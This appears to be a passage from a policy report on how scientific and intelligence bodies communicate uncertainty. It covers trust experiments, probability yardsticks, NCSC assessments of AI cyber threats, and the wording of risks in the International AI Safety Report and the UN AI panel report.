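The IPCC's confidence levels combine evidence and agreement, but readers could react differently to a lack of data than to disagreement among scientists. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested this in three British studies with 6,489 people, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. They told participants how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die, which was 8 in April 2020. Some participants also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed, and others that it was uncertain because data were lacking. Both reasons lowered trust by almost the same amount.

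The table compares results for the three kinds of message. Each loss is relative to readers who saw the same information with nothing added. The topics differed, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Added information | Loss of trust in the information (effect size) |
|---|---|
| Range beside the best estimate | 0.15 |
| Sentence saying only that the number is uncertain | 0.55 |
| Label of low-quality evidence, American infographic | 0.25 |
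| Label of low-quality evidence, British death rate | 0.31 |
| Quality uncertain because experts disagree | 0.24 |
| Quality uncertain because data are lacking | 0.28 |

Reviews of the wider literature are more negative about the effects of disagreement. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 48 experiments and found that most of the harm to credibility and belief came from experiments that presented uncertainty as conflict among scientists, which never had a positive effect. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and estimated the effect of disagreement at −0.12, while admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09. Both effects are tiny, so although the research supports the claim that conflict lowers trust, it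 does not show a large drop.

The British studies may have found no special effect of disagreement because of how it was reported. In those studies, one source mentioned it in half a sentence. In other experiments, half the experts say that studies link aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half deny it. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a source loses credibility in such cases compared with one reporting that all the experts agree there is uncertainty. An assessment team that agrees the evidence is inconclusive should therefore say that it agrees.

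A team assessing AI risk may not agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, sorted them into those who regard AI as a controllable tool and those who regard it as an uncontrollable agent. When a panel is split like this, a joint statement that "the evidence is uncertain" would lower trust less than reporting the split, but it would also hide the disagreement, which a government needs to know about.

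### Believers and sceptics

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect, and the pooled result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. This is the best available answer to the fear that admitting uncertainty discredits an institution, but it doesn't cover trust in the finding itself. The lack of an overall effect can also hide a loss of trust among some readers that cancels a gain among others.

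The 2025 experiments by Dries and colleagues suggest what such averages may hide. They asked 1,001 Americans whether extreme weather had become more common in the United States since 1900. Participants then read that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent. Some versions also said that this was uncertain and explained why.

Without a statement of uncertainty, people trusted evidence more when it fitted their beliefs. A reader whose beliefs fitted the evidence one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) better than another's trusted it about half a standard deviation more. With the statement, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Readers who already agreed with the evidence trusted it less when told it was uncertain, and readers who doubted it trusted it more. A similar experiment with 601 people on vaccine safety found a weaker version of the same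 pattern. Van der Bles and colleagues found that prior attitudes made no difference to how people reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, possibly because a migration total is less contentious than a claim about vaccines or hurricanes.

Stating the uncertainty also changed what people believed, even though they rated the hedged message as less trustworthy. Those who had read that hurricanes were increasing became less sure of it when they learned of the uncertainty, including those who had believed from the start that the weather was worsening.

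*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official texts written to persuade with balanced versions of the same texts. The balanced versions set out the risks and benefits, the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. About 1,960 unvaccinated British adults read one of the two versions of a text about COVID-19 vaccines, and 1,034 people read one of the two versions of a text about a new nuclear power plant.

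Readers trusted the balanced and persuasive vaccine texts almost equally. On nuclear power, the balanced text scored 4.92 out of 7 for trust and the persuasive one 4.70. In both studies, people sceptical of the technology trusted the balanced text more. Only the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. The balanced texts differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, so the experiments can't show how much stating uncertainty contributed to these results.

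Readers trusted the persuasive nuclear text less, but it still produced more support for building the plant. An office that judges its communication by public support would choose that text and would not notice the trust it had lost among the people who most needed convincing.

### When the finding changes

Most of these experiments measure trust once, right after participants read the message. The case for stating uncertainty is stronger when the evidence later shifts. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the best new research put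 it nearer 40%.

Before the new research, both groups trusted the representative equally. Afterwards trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the flat 60%, leaving their trust lower by an effect size of 0.34. The hedged announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range, but it seems to have helped by preparing people for a change. It also used softer language throughout, such as saying that the vaccine would "hopefully" drive down infections, so the range may not explain the whole difference.

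Other pandemic experiments had similar results. In a December 2020 experiment with 2,165 participants, Stedtnitz et al. found that governments lost little trust at first when they reported uncertainty about vaccines. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a statement from a fictitious health authority that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. They concluded that stating uncertainty protects trust when such a finding changes.

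Stating uncertainty matters more for AI than for most subjects. The International AI Safety Report made a statement about autonomous cyberattacks that is now outdated. A government that had treated that statement as settled would have more reason to doubt the next edition than one that had read it as a judgment likely to change soon.

### Warranted trust

People who fear that stating uncertainty lowers trust assume that the earlier level of trust was right. Kerr and colleagues distinguish trust, which the audience gives, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the communicator, and note that people can trust untrustworthy communicators and distrust trustworthy ones. Trust is warranted when it matches the reliability of the source or finding.

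Suppose an assessment contains 20 findings. Ten rest on strong evidence, and nine of those will hold up. The other ten rest on weak evidence, and five of those will hold up. If a reader sees no labels for strength of evidence and assumes it is all strong, they will expect 18 findings to hold up, but only 14 will. Accurate labels, properly understood, would lower that reader's trust in the weak findings from 90% to 50% and leave trust in the strong ones at 90%. A researcher who measured average trust would record a fall from 90% to 70%, which is the share of findings that will hold up.

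In discussing their own results, van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain has good reason to trust it a little less after learning that it is.

Nobody knows how reliable the infographic or the death rate was, so these experiments can't show whether readers lost the right amount of trust. Readers did trust evidence labelled "high" quality more than evidence labelled "low", so their trust followed the strength of the evidence. Their trust mostly did not follow it when they were given ranges, because they responded about the same to a narrow range as to one four times as wide. The word "estimated" did not lower trust because readers missed the uncertainty altogether, so a format that preserves trust may have failed to inform readers.

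Readers who are right to trust the evidence less can also wrongly conclude that the effect is small. People who saw the "low quality" label trusted the information less and also rated eye protection as less effective. When evidence is weak, readers should move back towards what they already had reason to believe, which may not be that the effect is small. Officials could likewise take weak evidence of a danger from AI as a sign that the danger is small. A report would guard against this by saying that the risk could be larger or smaller than the studies suggest, preferably with a range to avoid the drawbacks of vague wording.

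### AI messages and official readers

Recent studies of messages about AI risk do not measure trust in the assessors. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an online experiment that showed people cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health questions. Some cards also explained how those risks arise. The experiment measured people's trust in the chatbots and their confidence about when to rely on them.

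*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about whether advanced AI could wipe out or disempower humanity. Their median estimate of the probability that it will, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. No self-described expert raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. Because the audience chose to come and there was no comparison group, the results show only that newcomers changed their estimates more often than experts did. The surveys did not measure the effect of stating uncertainty.

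In an experiment described in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed US state legislators' offices about AI policy and found that stories drew as much interest as expert information. They counted link clicks and webinar sign-ups, which measure attention but don't show whether the offices believed what they read.

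Some evidence suggests that officials would respond to labels of evidence quality. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* compares legislators' and the public's beliefs about the budget effects of proposed policies. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased but improved when they received expert research. Schneider and colleagues also cite work showing that panels writing clinical guidelines make strong recommendations more often when the evidence is high quality. Neither result concerns trust in an assessment body.

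The results of the public experiments may not fully apply to governments. Dries and colleagues found in their 2026 review that most of the experiments used invented communicators, whereas a ministry already has an opinion of the IPCC or the AI report, and may have a grievance against it. The ranges were also narrow compared with those in AI forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* notes that people may trust very wide ranges less, although the evidence on this conflicts.

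The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested whether people with a political motive would use stated uncertainty to discredit a finding. The participants rated texts privately and had nothing to gain by discrediting them. In a negotiation, a delegation that wants to block a rule on AI can quote "low confidence" whether or not it trusts the finding.

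## Intelligence probability scales and Britain's AI cyber threat assessments

Intelligence analysts write for ministers and senior officials, whom most of the experiments on trust did not include. Analysts were arguing about probability words decades before the IPCC existed, and Britain now assesses AI with the kind of scale that came out of those arguments.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board responsible for the text. He wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the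 official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

The board's members had reviewed and approved the sentence without discovering that they disagreed about the probability it expressed. Like the IPCC's authors later, they had found it easier to agree on a word than on a number.

Kent and a lawyer colleague, Max Foster, tried to give probability phrases fixed meanings. They began with 11 phrases but decided that intelligence evidence could not support that many distinctions. Their final table had five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They kept "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it.

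Some colleagues welcomed the table and others laughed at it. Kent called his main opponents "poets" because they thought writers on such matters could convey only a general sense, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. The article printed after his, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gave him some support. Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible".

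Kent's office also tried to stop readers from copying a table without its warning. Once, when it had to guess how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, it printed a notice in red across the tables forbidding anyone to use them without the full warning. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level table had only a column header for this purpose.

### The British and American scales

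Britain now has a fixed scale of the kind Kent wanted. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "Probability Yardstick" of seven terms: "remote chance" (up to about 5%), "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%), "likely" or "probable" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% to just under 100%). The gaps between the ranges keep neighbouring terms distinct but leave no term for an even chance. Kent banned phrases like "realistic possibility", though here it has a defined range.

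The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It gives analysts two sets of seven terms and strongly discourages mixing them. One set runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", the other from "remote" to "nearly certain".

| Word | Britain | United States | IPCC |
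|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–75% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British and American intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

If the IPCC calls the collapse of an ice shelf "unlikely", the chance could be 1%, but if a security agency calls an automated cyberattack "unlikely", the chance is at least 25%. A British minister who assumes from the shared word that the two events are equally likely could be wrong by a factor of 25.

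Both countries also ask analysts to state their confidence. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information they have, the rigour of their analysis and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a sentence on where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

The National Intelligence University traces the American rules to the intelligence failure over Iraq. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence terms without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 directive told analysts to explain the basis for each confidence level. The current directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC routinely combines the two, as in "very unlikely (medium confidence)".

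### The cyber centre's assessments of AI

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three assessments of what AI will do for attackers. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (NCSC, 2026), published this autumn, extends the projections to 2028. The NCSC also made forecasts about AI in its annual review of 3 November 2026, which Constantin (2026) covers in *NCSC annual review*.

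The table gives some of the main judgments. The ranges come from the yardstick, which the NCSC printed once in each of the 2024 and 2025 assessments, near the front, rather than beside each judgment.

| Date | Judgment | Wording | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
| January 2024 | Criminals' use of AI to gain access will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | 55–75% |
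| January 2024 | Expertise, money and data will matter less over time | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| May 2025 | AI tools will help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027 | Almost certainly | 95% to under 100% |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag or stand still | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
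| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |

In a 2024 document, the NCSC stated that it uses the yardstick for every assessment, judgment or prediction, but it used no probability word when it predicted there that AI would make it difficult for everyone to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine. It also graded how much AI would help each type of attacker on a second scale, which rises from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift". Few readers would guess that plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". One entry, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives a probability instead of a size.

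In the 2025 assessment, five of the six paragraphs of key judgments contain "almost certainly". Some of these judgments are close to truisms, such as the judgment that poor security will give attackers more opportunities to misuse AI. Others leave out the size of the effect. The judgment that AI will increase the frequency of attacks would be correct even if attacks rose by only 1%, so a minister deciding how much to spend on defence learns little from knowing that the increase is almost certain.

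The less certain judgments are more useful but easier to misread. "Unlikely" allows up to a 35% chance of fully automated, advanced attacks, which is high for something so damaging. Kent warned in 1964 that an analyst who gave something important a 30% chance and called it "unlikely" would probably sound more negative than intended. Juanchich and colleagues later found a similar effect with climate forecasts.

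Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment gives a confidence rating, although under official guidance one accompanies the yardstick. Under UK government standards, analysts are also expected to state the quality of their information. The minister who launched the 2025 assessment described it as declassified, so a fuller version with ratings may exist. The public texts contain hints of how stable the judgments are. The NCSC assumed in 2024 that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and in 2025 it wrote that "technical surprise is likely".

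The NCSC also does not link its judgments to specific evidence, saying only that it combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It has a good reason to withhold some details, since describing a source can expose it. But secrecy makes the missing confidence ratings matter more. Someone who doubts an IPCC finding can look up the chapter behind it, but readers of an NCSC assessment cannot tell whether an "almost certainly" is based on intercepted messages between criminals or on the analysts' general expectations.

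### From assessment to headline

In the 2024 assessment, analysts judged it "likely" that criminals' use of AI would contribute to the ransomware threat. The NCSC's press release, issued the same day, said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, "including ransomware". The release therefore expressed more certainty about ransomware than the analysts had, since cyberattacks can increase overall without every type increasing.

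Law firms then used different probability terms when they told their clients about the threat. Slaughter and May's *GCHQ warns that AI will increase the global cyber threat* used "likely" for ransomware, while Alston & Bird wrote "almost certainly" and "particularly ransomware". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance and "almost certainly" means at least 95%.

In 2025, some accounts of the NCSC's assessment sounded more certain than the original, and others less certain. The NCSC's own press release said a divide "will emerge" between organisations that keep pace with AI threats and those that do not, while the assessment said this would "almost certainly" happen. Pat McFadden, the minister, said AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. Tech Monitor, by contrast, reported that AI tools would "likely" help attackers exploit known flaws, which the NCSC had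 called almost certain. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, quoted the main judgment correctly but then wrote that this "could" increase the frequency of threats, although the NCSC had included the increase in the judgment itself.

The 2026 forecast about ransomware on critical infrastructure used the term "highly likely", which means 80–90% on the yardstick. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years, with no probability word. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), has "will face" in its headline and "will likely face" in its first sentence. The reporter presumably used "likely" in its everyday sense, but readers who know the yardstick would take it to mean 55–75%.

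Numbers can change in the same way. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave at the defence think tank in June 2026. He said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May, and that around 75% were probably linked to states. That is about 150 state-linked incidents, or 12 to 13 a month. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* attributed all 200 to hostile states and placed them within five months, a rate of 40 a month.

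### Checking the 2024 judgments

The main judgment of January 2024, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years, is hard to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports 204 nationally significant incidents in the NCSC's previous annual review, and quotes Horne calling the number "fairly steady" at the centre's 2026 conference. The review published in November counted 80 in the year to August 2026. At face value, serious incidents fell by about 60% while AI improved. Such a large drop after a steady spring suggests that the definition may have changed, and neither figure shows how many attacks used AI.

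The NCSC also judged that the threat up to 2025 would come from improvements to existing methods. This judgement has held up well, even beyond that date. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. However, this evidence comes from the agency that made the forecast.

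In the same November report, the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The "realistic possibility" that expertise and money would matter less over time has therefore at least partly come about. The 2024 odds could still have been right, because events with a 45% chance happen nearly half the time.

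Testing an agency's use of its probability scale requires a set of judgments. If the NCSC made 20 forecasts at "highly likely", between 16 and 18 of them should come true. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian strategic intelligence analysts in this way and found the accuracy very good. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as they expressed more doubt than their record justified. Scoring the NCSC would require forecasts with measurable outcomes and dates, and its judgment that AI will "increase the volume and heighten the impact" of cyber attacks is not such a forecast.

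The NCSC also describes the threat in terms that the yardstick doesn't cover. In January 2024 its chief executive called AI's use in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" and said it did not transform the risk landscape in the near term. The NCSC's annual review (2024), published later that year, opens by stating that AI is "transforming the cyber threat". In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). British standards require analysts to explain when a key judgment has changed, but an outsider cannot tell whether the shift during 2024 was a new judgment or a different speaker's choice of words. By December 2026 the AI Security Institute's latest test results gave plenty of reason for stronger language.

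### Numbers against words

The official British argument for using words instead of numbers is that "55%" would look too precise, because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. Kent's opponents likewise accused him of giving language a bogus precision. He found it harder to answer their argument that many readers are "poets" too and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it.

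Experiments support the second argument but point to a different remedy. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 924 people read statements using the terms of Directive 203. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after the term, some could hover over the term to see its range, some could click to open the full table, and a comparison group was given no numbers.

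When the text included the numerical range, 66% of interpretations on average matched the American standard, compared with 32% without numbers. Putting the ranges in a clickable table or showing them on hover did not help much. The NCSC prints the yardstick once at the front, which is closer to the clickable table than to including ranges in the text.

The 66% partly reflects people copying the numbers in front of them. That does not count against the format, because copying gives readers the right range. About a third of the interpretations still did not match, which is more worrying.

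Ho and colleagues, who based their climate scale on readers' own usage, also built a scale for intelligence. It matched people's understanding better than the scales that the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. The British government now says that its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Its present yardstick is a later scale, so the study cannot show whether that is true.

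*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin's 2021 experiment with 1,202 people, tested whether probability words are needed at all. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone, and adding words to numbers gave no further benefit. This result goes further than Budescu's recommendation to the IPCC, which was to pair words with numbers.

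*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) reports two experiments, the first of which included 41 intelligence analysts. The analysts were split about equally between preferring words and preferring numbers, while most of the other participants preferred numbers. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative.

About a quarter of the analysts gave inconsistent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when asked at different points in the session. Both analysts and non-analysts confused confidence with probability. The American ban on putting the two in one sentence therefore targets a real problem, but the experiments did not test whether separate sentences solve it.

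Evidence from a forecasting tournament also counters the charge that numerical probabilities are falsely precise. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that they became less accurate when rounded to the categories that intelligence phrases represent. The finer numbers therefore contained real information, even though most rested on judgment. Tournament questions have clear outcomes and deadlines, so precise numbers may improve accuracy less for judgments as loose as most of the NCSC's.

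In *Words or numbers?* (2021), Dhami and Mandel accept that numerical probabilities are harder to get from analysts and that some readers handle them badly. They think training can reduce both problems, but that words are inherently vague. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, but the American standard still relies on words.

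Numbers are also easily quoted without their context, as happened with the 77% from DARPA's contest. But the NCSC's words were conveyed no more faithfully, and a range is harder to turn into a headline than a single figure. Had the NCSC written in 2024 that AI would "likely (55–75%)" add to the ransomware threat, its press office would have had to contradict a printed number to present the claim as almost certain.

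## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel state uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report use "likely" without giving a probability range, whereas Britain's cyber analysts use it to mean a 55–75% chance. The opening pages of the International AI Safety Report 2026 explain its scope, independence and review but have no table linking words to probabilities. The 2024 and 2025 editions had no such table either. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines no likelihood or confidence terms in its July report. Readers have to judge from the phrasing how sure the experts are.

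### Who writes the reports and who controls the text

The International AI Safety Report appeared as an interim version in May 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. Two short updates on capabilities and risk management followed that autumn, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Throughout, Bengio has chaired the work and the writers have had the final say over the text.

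More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. According to Bengio and colleagues, the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate.

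The document's executive summary describes a text written "with guidance from over 100 independent experts", but its introduction puts more than 100 experts on the writing team, about three times the actual number of authors.

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They first met in March, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published their report on 1 July. Neither governments nor the UN had to approve it. The panel lists no outside reviewers and describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step, so outsiders checked the February report more than the July one.

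The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended involving member states deeply, as the IPCC does, because this can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy. The UN instead had the panel describe the evidence and governments discuss policy separately, at the Global Dialogue. According to the UN transcript of the launch briefing, Bengio defended this separation by saying that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and he gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example.

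The two assessments are not independent. Bengio leads both, and two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites the February report repeatedly, including for its account of the evidence dilemma. A minister who finds the same warning in both should not treat it as two separate findings.

### What the writers use instead of a scale

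Both groups of writers use several devices to show uncertainty.

| Device | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose probability words | Slower, steady and much faster progress by 2030 are all "plausible" | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |
| Camps of experts | "Some expect" new jobs to offset losses, while "others argue" that employment and wages could fall | Some experts link recent election cases to AI-enabled interference, while others dispute this |
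| Evidence gaps | A list in each section | One list of seven areas near the end |
| Pictures of the future | Four scenarios, plus commissioned forecasts | "Possible" short-, medium- and long-term trajectories |
| Statement about agreement | Contributors "differ on some points" | "Broad consensus" among members |

Bengio and colleagues call three futures "plausible". Only one of them can happen, so at least one has a probability of a third or less. A government can infer from the word that it should not ignore a future, but not how much it should spend to prepare for it. Suppose $10 million spent now on emergency planning would prevent $200 million of damage if AI progress accelerates dramatically, and would be wasted otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. "Plausible" could describe a 2% chance, at which the plan prevents $4 million of damage on average,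 or a 30% chance, at which it prevents $60 million.

The word "likely" covers very different claims in the same executive summary and the pages around it. AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", with no date given. Adoption rates in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%", which is a guess about the present. Risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is practically certain because such incidents already happen. A reader who took "likely" to mean practically certain in all three claims would put far too much trust in the first two.

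Phrases like "some experts" leave out how many experts are on each side and how good their arguments are. Bengio gave reporters more to judge by in July, when he said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, that there is no evidence for this, and that companies' progress could still stall the next month.

In their statement on agreement, the panel's members report a broad consensus that does not require anyone to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". At the launch, Ressa described the text differently, as "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

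These descriptions can differ considerably. Suppose a report has 50 findings and four of the 40 members reject each one. Every finding then has 90% support, which most people would call a broad consensus, but the average member rejects five findings. The panel does not show which findings had everyone's support. Ressa's "floor" assumes that negotiation removes only alarming claims. She said that the most contested findings required the most evidence and negotiation. That would apply equally to a reassuring claim that some members disputed.

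### Two risks in five documents

The table shows how the documents describe the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons and the risk that humans will lose control of AI systems.

| Document | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose the risk, but future threats are "hard to rule out" | Experts disagree about how plausible it is |
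| First edition, January 2025 | One company raised its rating of its best model from "low" to "medium" | Some experts think it implausible, some likely, and others a "modest-likelihood risk" |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that new models could assist novices | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving |
| UN report, July 2026 | AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | The risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more independence |
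| UN brief, September 2026 | Outside its subject | Some experts consider extreme outcomes "plausible" and others "highly unlikely" |

The entries are hard to compare from one document to the next. On biological weapons, they describe the evidence in 2024, a company's rating in 2025, companies' doubts in February 2026 and a trend in July. The wording suggests growing concern, and concern probably did grow, but a reader cannot work out by how much.

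The wording on loss of control is no easier to follow. The 2025 International AI Safety Report at least grouped experts by how likely they thought the outcome was. The executive summary of the 2026 edition describes what current systems can do but not how likely experts think loss of control is. The UN report uses the phrase "grows significantly" without giving a starting point, so it could mean a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 10% to 30%.

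The UN panel lists examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, jobs, biological and chemical misuse, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects on people and societies. Loss of control is not on this list of evidence gaps, even though the panel stated in September that there is no reliable estimate of how likely the extreme outcomes are. A reader could reasonably infer from the omission that the panel was more confident about that risk than about jobs.

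### "Could not rule out"

The phrase about biological weapons in the 2026 International AI Safety Report came from AI companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not determined whether the model passed its danger threshold, which is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

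Bengio and colleagues summarise these decisions three times in the first pages of the 2026 edition.

| Place | Who or what fell short | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| List of developments since 2025 | Testing "could not rule out" | Models could "meaningfully help novices" develop biological weapons |
| Executive summary | Developers "could not exclude" | Models could "assist novices" in developing biological or chemical weapons |
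| Introduction | Developers "were unable to confidently rule out" | Models could "assist novices with weapon development" |

The differences in wording change the claim. A model could help a novice without "meaningfully" helping. If the adverb is dropped, the claim is close to trivial, because a good textbook can also assist a novice, and the executive summary has just said that AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions. "Confidently" suggests that the companies may have thought the danger improbable but were not sure enough to act on that belief. None of the three versions includes OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

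A test can have reassuring results and still not rule out a risk. Suppose a company gives ten novices access to its model and asks each to complete a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon, and all ten fail. By the usual 5% statistical threshold, the company still cannot exclude a success rate of 25% among novices, because at that rate all ten would fail about 6% of the time. If it tested 100 novices and all of them failed, it could exclude a success rate above about 3%. A company that saw five of its ten novices succeed could also truthfully report that it "could not rule out" meaningful help, so a minister who hears the phrase cannot tell which result the company got.

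The phrase does not give the probability of an attack either, because an attacker would also have to want to cause mass harm, obtain materials, carry out the other steps and avoid detection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that one of these unknowns, how much material barriers still hold people back, remains difficult to assess.

The phrase describes a rule for making decisions. The companies had decided in advance to add safeguards unless they could show that a model was safe enough, so an inconclusive test was sufficient reason to act. This rule makes sense when the safeguard imposes little burden and the possible harm is enormous. But restricting laboratory supplies would burden thousands of legitimate researchers, so a government considering it would need to know more than that a test was inconclusive.

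By July the UN panel had stated as a finding that studies show AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents. It gave no reference for this claim, so the rest of the sentence, on how poorly researchers understand the extent of the risk, is essential. That sentence is in the list of gaps on page 45. In the executive summary, the panel tells ministers only that advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI in several fields, including biotechnology.

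### The July report in the news

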